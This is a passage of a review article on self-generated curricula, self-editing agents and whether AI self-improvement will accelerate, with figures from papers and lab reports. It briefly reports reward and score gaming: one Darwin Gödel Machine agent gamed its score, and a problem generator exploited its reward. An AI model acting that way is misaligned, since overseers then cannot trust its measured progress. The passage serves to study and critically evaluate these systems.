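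Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which none can gain by changing, and the adversary and antagonist together have found their best response. They acknowledge that training several agents at once may never reach such an equilibrium. The antagonist also limits how hard the mazes get, since the adversary gets no reward for a solvable maze that defeats both agents.

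PAIRED's practical estimate of regret can also reward the adversary for randomness. To reduce noise, it takes the antagonist's best return over several episodes and subtracts the protagonist's average. If a task gave a return of 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss and the antagonist had four attempts, its best return would average 0.94 and the protagonist's mean return would be 0.5. The adversary would receive a reward of 0.44 for a task that nobody can learn, a problem much like that of the noisy television.

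PAIRED still worked better than the alternatives on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. In one called Labyrinth, its agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for minimax training and none for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, the other agents never succeeded, and the PAIRED agents succeeded in only 18% of trials, which is far from mastery.

### The Adaptive Agent's curriculum

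The Adaptive Agent, which adapts to new tasks through its memory, trained on a much larger set of problems. These problems take place in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world where rules determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they are near each other, and the agent may have to discover this by experiment.

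The curriculum in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* selects tasks but doesn't invent them. It draws on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made before training by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most tasks drawn at random from such a pool are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so the paper tests two ways of choosing better ones. "No-op filtering" compares the agent's scores on a task with those of a policy that does nothing, and uses the task only if the comparison meets certain conditions. Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains repeatedly on those. It measures regret only on the last attempt, so the archive tends to hold tasks on which the agent can still improve after adapting.

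An ablation in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compared both methods with uniform random sampling. Both gave much higher median scores than random sampling, on the first attempt and after several, and used training experience more efficiently. Prioritised replay worked better than the other method, particularly when the agent had many attempts. The tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method selected for complexity. Each curve comes from a single training run, which the researchers justify by the small variation between runs elsewhere.

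The number of tasks and the complexity of the worlds also mattered. Agents of the same size did better when trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger agent. A larger network helped less when the worlds were simpler, even with the same number of tasks.

### When simulated worlds run out

Progress is hard to measure without a set target, so Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, count the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any of the agents produced so far and that the system eventually solved. By this count, the original POET's progress levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Its courses used a few obstacle types with fixed shapes, and it had tried most of the interesting combinations.

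Enhanced POET generates its courses with small neural networks that can grow more complex, so in theory it can produce any landscape. It needed a new way to recognise novelty because it could no longer compare courses by a short list of stump heights and gap widths. The new measure ranks all the agents by how well they do on each course. If a course produces a very different ranking from the others, it probably requires a different skill. For example, a walker that holds one leg high may come first among tall stumps but comes last on flat ground, where the raised leg wastes energy.

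With these changes, the count kept rising almost steadily for the full 60,000 rounds of the experiment, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses take longer to solve. Wang and colleagues still expect such a simple world to run out of passable courses, but they attribute this limit to the world and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded. The comparison with the original POET partly supports them, but the two versions differed in more than their terrain. The count also measures only how many new courses the system solves, and many of its agents are specialists that do badly on one another's courses.

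The Adaptive Agent reached a similar limit. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month of training because of its limited task space and the size of its network.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues proposed replacing hand-written worlds with learned ones. Genie and similar models learn from video to generate scenes that respond to actions. Combined with learned models of reward, they could supply far more varied and realistic tasks than XLand. But the proposal would give up the hand-written rules that all the systems above use to judge success. POET's physics simulator determines whether a walker has fallen, and XLand's rules determine whether the agent has met its goal. In a learned world, models would predict these outcomes, and an agent could earn reward by exploiting prediction errors without learning anything useful.

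### Language models that set their own problems

Language models can generate tasks by writing questions, without a simulated world. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them, starting from examples it wrote itself. Each task involves a program, its input and its output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several input–output pairs. A code interpreter runs every proposed program and rejects any that fail to run, do something unsafe or give different results on different runs. Running the programs also provides correct answers that don't depend on the model's judgment.

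R-Zero, from the same year, trains two copies of a base model. As Chen, Wang and Qu describe it, one copy, the Challenger, learns to write problems at the limit of what the other, the Solver, can do, and the two improve together without any human-written tasks. This is close to PAIRED's idea, but the tasks are text problems instead of mazes. Agent0 applies the same approach to agents that use tools.

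When no interpreter can check the answers, a common substitute is self-consistency, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. This works if the most frequent answer is usually right. But suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the more frequent answer. After three rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 87% of the time and the right one about 10%, even though its reward has risen throughout.

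Evidence from actual systems also suggests that self-generated training can fail over many rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several projects in which the gains from such training stalled or reversed as it continued. One study it cites attributes the plateau to a problem generator that had learned to exploit its reward. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that when models are retrained on their own output, errors in self-made labels tend to grow from round to round, and damage can appear after only a few rounds. In theory, a language model retrained this way with no human data ends up repeating a single output. Collapse comes sooner when each round uses a higher share of synthetic data.

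*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) measures the decay directly in a system that labels speech recordings for emotion and emphasis, trains on its labels and then labels again. When the system trained for 50 passes over the data between labelling rounds, the F1 score of its emphasis labels in one test fell from about 0.45 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Ten passes per round gave the most reliable labels. The amount of training between rounds therefore matters, but we can infer little from these figures about how quickly a language model's answers to mathematics problems would decay.

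Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, asked why some self-play keeps working and some fails. They note that recent systems report strong gains in reasoning but are often unstable. Their experiments separate the gate, which decides which proposed tasks enter the training pool, from the reward for solving admitted tasks. A strict gate kept training stable with every reward they tried, including self-consistency, but none of these rewards kept it stable without the gate. Chen, Wang and Qu's summary that collapse is the default if either the gate or the reward fails is therefore too strong for these results.

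When the solver was rewarded for self-consistency, a proposer with access to correct answers caused collapse faster than one without them. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's cleaner tasks, which gave the solver the quickest route to agreeing with itself for the wrong reasons.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) combines an external check with limits on what the model may propose. It starts with a given set of mathematical problems. For each one that the Solver hasn't yet solved, a Conjecturer writes a related but simpler version, and the Solver attempts both. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, checks every solution. Its standard of correctness stays fixed as the model changes, but it will accept valid proofs of any number of pointless theorems. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics could end up pursuing obscure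 results. Tying new problems to the given ones makes this less likely, but it also means that people still choose the direction in which the system explores.

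## Agents that rewrite their own code

Generating new tasks gives an agent more to learn from, but the agent gets better at learning only if the improver also changes. Language models make the improver easier to change because they can read and write programs. If the improver is part of the agent's scaffold (the prompts and code around the model), the model can rewrite it. Most systems of this kind don't change the model's weights, because editing a file takes far less compute than retraining a model, and a person can read the edit.

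### STOP: an improver applied to itself

STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, starts with a short program, the seed improver. The program takes a first solution to some task and a way of scoring solutions, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. Because the improver is a program too, it can also work on its own code. Its score is then the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of ordinary tasks:

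$$U(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(s_i)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the first solution to task $i$, $I(s_i)$ is the improver's version of it, and $u_i$ is the scoring function for that task. In a hypothetical example, the seed improver's solutions score 40, 50 and 60 points on three tasks, and a rewritten improver's solutions score 45, 50 and 70. The average rises from 50 to 55, so the rewrite is an improvement.

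According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, STOP tested the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks with the same first solutions, which makes this a crossed test. STOP showed that an improver can improve itself with GPT-4, but not with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Rewriting an improver is a hard programming task, and a model that does it badly gains nothing from the attempt.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

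The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It starts with one agent, built around a model whose weights never change, and keeps an archive of all the working versions it has produced. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many children have a worse one.
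2. A language model examines the parent's code and the record of one of its attempts at a coding task, including the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks and, if it does well enough, fifty more.
5. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

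Keeping weaker agents serves the same purpose as POET's collection of walkers and courses, because the route to a good agent may go through a worse one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a similar rule for choosing parents, which gives agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and $n_i$ is the number of its working children. Take an archive of three agents that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and have four children, one child and none. Their chances of selection are 22%, 38% and 40%. The best agent has already had several chances to produce something better, so the rule favours the other two.

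On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 0.140 to 0.380 on fifty of the tasks it used during the search. On the full benchmark, most of which it had not used, the score rose from 0.142 to 0.307, so about a third of the gain on the search tasks did not carry over. The search ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent that was tested on up to 60 tasks, so it could require as many as 4,800 attempts at coding tasks.

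A successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, compares an agent's record on a task with that of an agent from another line of descent and uses the differences to guide the next edit. Its gains shrank more on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but that the finished scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points on two other coding benchmarks.

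The evidence supports the claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine became a better product, but that it also became a better improver can only be inferred. Editing an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should edit itself better. This is plausible for coding but wouldn't hold for an agent learning to write poetry. The second step also never changes, so the system always looks for improvements in the same way. Its developers compared the full system with a version whose improver stayed fixed, but this has the same limitation as the SelfSearch comparison and can't replace a crossed test. High scores may also be misleading, since one of the agents learned to game its score.

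### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

Zhang and colleagues removed the fixed second step by building a hyperagent, a single program that contains both the agent that does the tasks and the improver (which they call the "meta agent"). The improver can edit any part of the program, including itself. The initial task agent just makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. The initial improver can run commands, edit files and see past results, and its one-sentence instruction is to modify any part of the code.

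The system cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. It is therefore bounded in Chen, Wang and Qu's sense, because the standard of success does not change.

A hyperagent should have less of an advantage on coding, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed step was designed for coding. Over five runs of 80 iterations, the hyperagent's median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained slightly less but started and finished higher. Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

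They then ran the system for 100 iterations on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and were tested on writing a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs, except for the starting agent and the human-designed baselines.

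| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Human-designed baseline | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would get about half right. The comparison with the human-designed reviewer is more useful. The hyperagents' median is 8 percentage points higher, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.590 to 0.750, so the advantage is uncertain.

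The robot result is smaller but in some ways more impressive. The human-designed reward function simply rewards height, and a robot can get stuck standing tall. Although the hyperagents had practised only on walking, they almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which gets its body higher than standing does.

Fixing the improver or removing the archive made the results significantly worse on both tasks. However, the fixed improver in this comparison was a weak baseline, the one with the one-sentence instruction. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed procedure for finding improvements, and its scores were not significantly different from the hyperagents'. The hyperagents seem to have found on their own roughly what a competent engineer would have supplied. That saves human work, but it doesn't yet show that an editable improver outperforms a well-designed fixed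 one.

### Measuring the ability to improve

Zhang and colleagues also measured the improver directly. Their measure, improvement@k, lets an improver $M$ produce up to $k$ new agents from a starting agent $A$, picks the best by its score on validation tasks, and records the gain on separate test tasks:

$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = \text{score}(A_{\text{best}}) - \text{score}(A)$$

The improver stays fixed during the measurement, so the result reflects how good it is at the start. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and gave them 50 iterations on a new problem, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics questions. They also transferred the two halves of the hyperagent separately:

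| Transferred from the earlier run | Improvement@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows amount to a crossed test, because they start from the same task agent, have the same number of iterations and differ only in the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count the transfer experiment as such a test because, they said, the task agent had moved along with the improver, but that objection applies to the last row and not to the third. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, had a median improvement@50 of zero on the same problem, so what they had learned about improving did not transfer.

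The transferred improvers had acquired tools for managing a long search. One had written code to record every version's score and calculate the trend. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. It noted that its latest paper reviewer had started accepting far too many papers (94%) and that accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52%, then planned stricter criteria for the next version. Notes like these are useful for almost any problem, which helps explain the transfer.

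This is good evidence that the improver got better, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. The initial improver got even the output format wrong in most of its runs, which left a lot of room for improvement. Grading mathematics also resembles reviewing papers, since both involve judging a document. The advantage from transfer also shrank over time. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 iterations, those that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

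Gains were smaller when the starting agent was already strong. Zhang and colleagues had a transferred improver start from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for this benchmark. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain of 0.04 over a good human design is useful, but much smaller than the gain of 0.63 over an agent that could not format its answers. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

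### AIDE²: promoting the new agent

AIDE², from the company Weco, uses one agent to search for better versions of another, which works on AI research problems. At first, a human-engineered agent directed the search. After 50 steps, the search settled on a new research agent, AIDE₄₇. A possible next step is for AIDE₄₇ to take over the search that produced it.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* proposes to allow this only if the new agent directs the search better than the old one, and calls the comparison an "ignition test". This is the crossed test mentioned earlier, which ended in a near tie. Each agent directed three searches of 50 steps, and all six started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve.

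With three searches per agent, the test could detect only a large difference. It also began with an agent that had already been through 50 steps of improvement, so there may have been few improvements left for either director to find. AIDE² had produced a new research agent, but its developers did not show that this agent was better at improving agents than the one people had built.

### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision: changing the weights as well

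A scaffold can only make better use of what the model already knows. MASS, the method in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), therefore alternates between changing the instructions around the model and changing the model itself. It uses one model for every role.

In the first half of a round, the model's weights stay fixed while it writes "workflows", instructions that tell several copies of itself how to divide up a task and work together. It then compares the results in pairs and keeps the workflow it judges best for each task. In the second half, the model solves tasks with these workflows and trains on the records of its work that it considers good. The next round begins with the updated weights. A habit that first required written instructions, such as having one copy check another's work, can thus become the model's ordinary behaviour.

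Because the model is also the improver, training may make it better at writing workflows. Chen, Zhu and Zheng list MASS among the few studies with a crossed test on a matched budget. In that test, the original model and the model after one round of training each wrote workflows for the same tasks, and the trained model did better.

The weak point is the evaluator. As with self-consistency, a model that judges its own work can reinforce its mistakes. A separate grader helps only if it doesn't share the model's bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out the resulting error:

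$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gain}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{true gain}] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(S_0)\big]$$

Here $b(S)$ is the amount by which the judge used during training overrates a system $S$, $S_0$ is the initial system, and $\lambda$ measures how much of that bias the outside grader shares. $\lambda$ is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's and 1 if the same judge does both jobs in the same way. If training raises the bias by 10 points and $\lambda$ is 0.5, a system that has not improved will appear to have gained 5 points, even on new tasks.

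In a self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

For MASS, one of the two outside judges was the same model that had generated the practice tasks. The judges found gains, but scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running tests. There is some evidence that MASS improved its improver, but a gain on those benchmarks would have made it much more convincing.

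### Would the same computation have done as well without self-improvement?

Searching for a better scaffold involves many attempts at tasks, and extra attempts help even when the scaffold doesn't improve. An agent that solves a problem 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries. Using more computation on a task, by sampling several answers or revising one repeatedly, is called test-time scaling. A fair comparison gives test-time scaling as much computation as the search uses.

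Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. "Harness" is another word for scaffold, and harness evolution means searching automatically for a better one. The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. Every method started with the same simple scaffold and had five attempts per task. The table shows results averaged over three models.

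| Method | No tests available: final answer correct | Tests available: solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold revised for all tasks together | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

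Without tests to show which attempts had worked, revising the scaffold for all tasks together made the agents slightly worse on average. With tests, it raised the share of tasks solved to 79.0%, less than either form of test-time scaling achieved. Most of that rise came from allowing five attempts, since a single attempt with the revised scaffold succeeded 69.7% of the time, only about 2 percentage points more than with the original.

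This comparison leaves out that the search only has to be run once, whereas test-time scaling uses extra compute on every new task. Even a modest gain could therefore justify the search if it carried over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching on 45 tasks, choosing a scaffold with 10 more, and trying it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but it showed no sign of a large one.

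These results don't apply directly to every system that rewrites its own code. Wang and colleagues tested one search method for five rounds, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80. They also note that Terminal-Bench may be a poor test because a capable model with a command line can already solve most of the tasks, and the rest may be too hard for the model with any scaffold.

They therefore tried two sets of long games. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to discover the rules by experiment, an agent with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools as it played. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2. The fixed and self-revising versions had the same budget of 2,000 actions. Letting the agents revise only their memory raised the scores less, to 59.3 and 25.9, so the tools they wrote for themselves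 helped too. Some of these compared successive screens or marked routes through a level. On games from the EdgeBench benchmark, the advantage was smaller, at 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

In the games, rewriting the scaffold was clearly a better use of the budget than repeatedly revising with a fixed one. But each agent adapted its scaffold to one game and was not required to do better on the next. The results show that agents can improve their own tools for a task, but not whether the agents became better at making tools.

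*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates the gains from scaffold searches into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder that might be a general improvement, and finds that the first two account for much of the total in many settings. It also warns that testing on new tasks is not enough to show that an evolved scaffold is useful in practice, because a search can produce an agent that just makes more model calls. Such an agent may do better on new tasks too, but it uses more compute on each one. Hyperagents could have gained this way, since its improver was able to add calls and retries to an agent that began with a single call.

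In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two existing search methods left the agent worse than its initial scaffold in 12 of 24 comparisons, by about ten percentage points in the worst case. The paper attributes this to choosing edits by their overall success rate. That rate varies by chance, so the methods can keep edits that scored well through luck and fail to detect harmful ones. The developers of a rival method made the comparison, but the explanation is consistent with the calculation in an earlier section, where a loop accepted several useless changes because of noise alone.

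Longer searches also appear to help. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), extending the search from 24 to 48 hours steadily raised the scores of scaffolds that two models had developed, although one model's validation score levelled off after 36 hours. The experiment varied only the length of the search, so it did not measure what repeated attempts would have achieved in the same time.

### What papers on recursive self-improvement measure

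To find out how common these problems are, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September 2026, so most were only weeks old. Their main analysis covers the 90 experimental studies that apply the term to their own system.

Nearly all of these studies tested the final system on something other than the tasks used to develop it, but only 60% used test tasks that had played no part in choosing between versions. 37% compared the system with an alternative given the same budget, and 19% included a control such as random feedback, which would show how much of the apparent progress comes from selection alone.

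Studies also rarely checked whether a result could be repeated, and only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested the outcomes independently. The obvious reason is the amount of computation, since one run may involve thousands of attempts at tasks or repeated training of a model. But a self-improving system builds each change on earlier ones, so a lucky early edit can affect everything that follows, and a single run can't show whether a good result came from the method or from that luck.

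The true figures for product testing may be lower. A language model helped with the first reading of the papers, and a human then read a random sample of 30 without seeing the model's answers. The two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader agreed with the human in 174 of those cases. In the corrected sample, 45% of self-described recursive systems had properly separate test tasks, and 14% had repeated, independently tested runs. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model overestimated how well studies separated testing from development.

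The search also missed much relevant work, because many papers on self-improvement don't use the phrase. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore looked at 20 well-known systems that another survey had selected, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. Tests of the product were again far more common than repeated runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted only STOP as having a proper crossed test, out of the eight systems whose developers claimed a better improver.

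In the newer studies, 22 of 23 comparisons of improvers favoured the proposed system. Only STOP, MASS, MetaRSI and Sivia ran a crossed test on a matched budget. Sivia's test compared an initial and a learned method for updating the same skill. The later improver won in MASS, MetaRSI and Sivia, while STOP's result depended on the model. SwarmRSI came close to running such a test, but it carried its research notes into the new tasks. The notes included parts of solutions, so its advantage could have come from already having some of the answers.

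## The argument that self-improvement will accelerate

Self-editing agents have not yet shown gains that reliably grow from round to round. The argument that such gains will come dates to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

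"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a century to do it. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems can improve the process that produces AI systems.
2. Each improvement makes the systems better at finding the next one.
3. New improvements don't become harder to find faster than the systems become better at finding them.
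4. The work doesn't run short of anything else it needs, such as computing power, experiments, data or reliable tests.

### The simplest model

Suppose that the first round of self-improvement gains 10 points and each later round gains $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds, the total gain is

$$10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1})$$

| $r$ | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
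|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.2 | 260 | 1,867 | None |

The number $r$ depends on how fast the improver gets better and how fast the problem gets harder. If the improver becomes 1.5 times as effective each round but improvements become twice as hard to find, $r$ is 0.75. Such a system is recursively self-improving, but its total gain will never exceed 40 points.

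The model leaves out time. If $r$ is 1.2 but each round takes 1.5 times as long as the last, the gain per month falls by 20% each round. The choice of scale also matters, since scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 rise by growing amounts but are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. In addition, $r$ may change between rounds, and it may reflect more than the system's own work. If engineers double the computing power every round, gains may grow without any contribution from the system.

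### A model with measurable parts

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace $r$ with quantities that researchers could in principle measure. They ask whether AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

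In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency $A$ rises when developers can train an equally capable model with less compute. AI capability $C$ depends on $A$ and on training compute. With $\dot A$ for the rate at which efficiency improves, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. If it is below 1, steady percentage growth takes more and more research effort. The product is the effect of the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn find better algorithms.

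If the sum stays at 0.8, the growth rate halves by the time efficiency has risen 32-fold. If it stays at 1.2, the growth rate doubles over the same rise. At 0.8, progress slows but never reaches a ceiling, unlike in the model with $r = 0.8$.

Economists have estimated the first term at well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Estimates for software and AI are also below 1 without further feedback, so the case for acceleration depends on the feedback loop through AI.

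To put numbers on it, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one measure of research effort, $R$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. They assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes the first factor 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in turn. That works out at about 15% more research effort per point, with continuous growth.

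Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is 9% per point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but is probably getting stronger.

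The threshold is uncertain, however, so the table shows what it would be at other growth rates. The tenfold figure comes from an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite but don't use, and the fivefold figure is invented.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

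The tenfold estimate covers all of model development, not just pretraining. Using it lowers the threshold to below 9% and reverses the conclusion. Faster growth in research effort would have the opposite effect. Such growth is a real possibility, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### What AI contributes inside laboratories

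There is good evidence that AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems, although nearly all the detailed figures come from the laboratories themselves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run trained models.

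OpenAI also asked its researchers where their main ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections, but they suggest that AI is beginning to do more than carry out instructions.

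Anthropic has published a comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research institute RAND, similarly conclude that no system any developer has disclosed sets its own research agenda. They also point out that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The last figure would be the most useful for judging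 whether one gain leads to another.

### Has progress sped up?

An agent can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress much if most of the time goes into the parts it can't do. The most detailed outside attempt to measure the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does not accept payment from the companies for this work. Cunningham works there, so the two analyses are not entirely independent.

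METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

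The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks and which models one includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone, but not once unreleased models are included.

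Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In a more cautious public account in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The disagreement still matters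 because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

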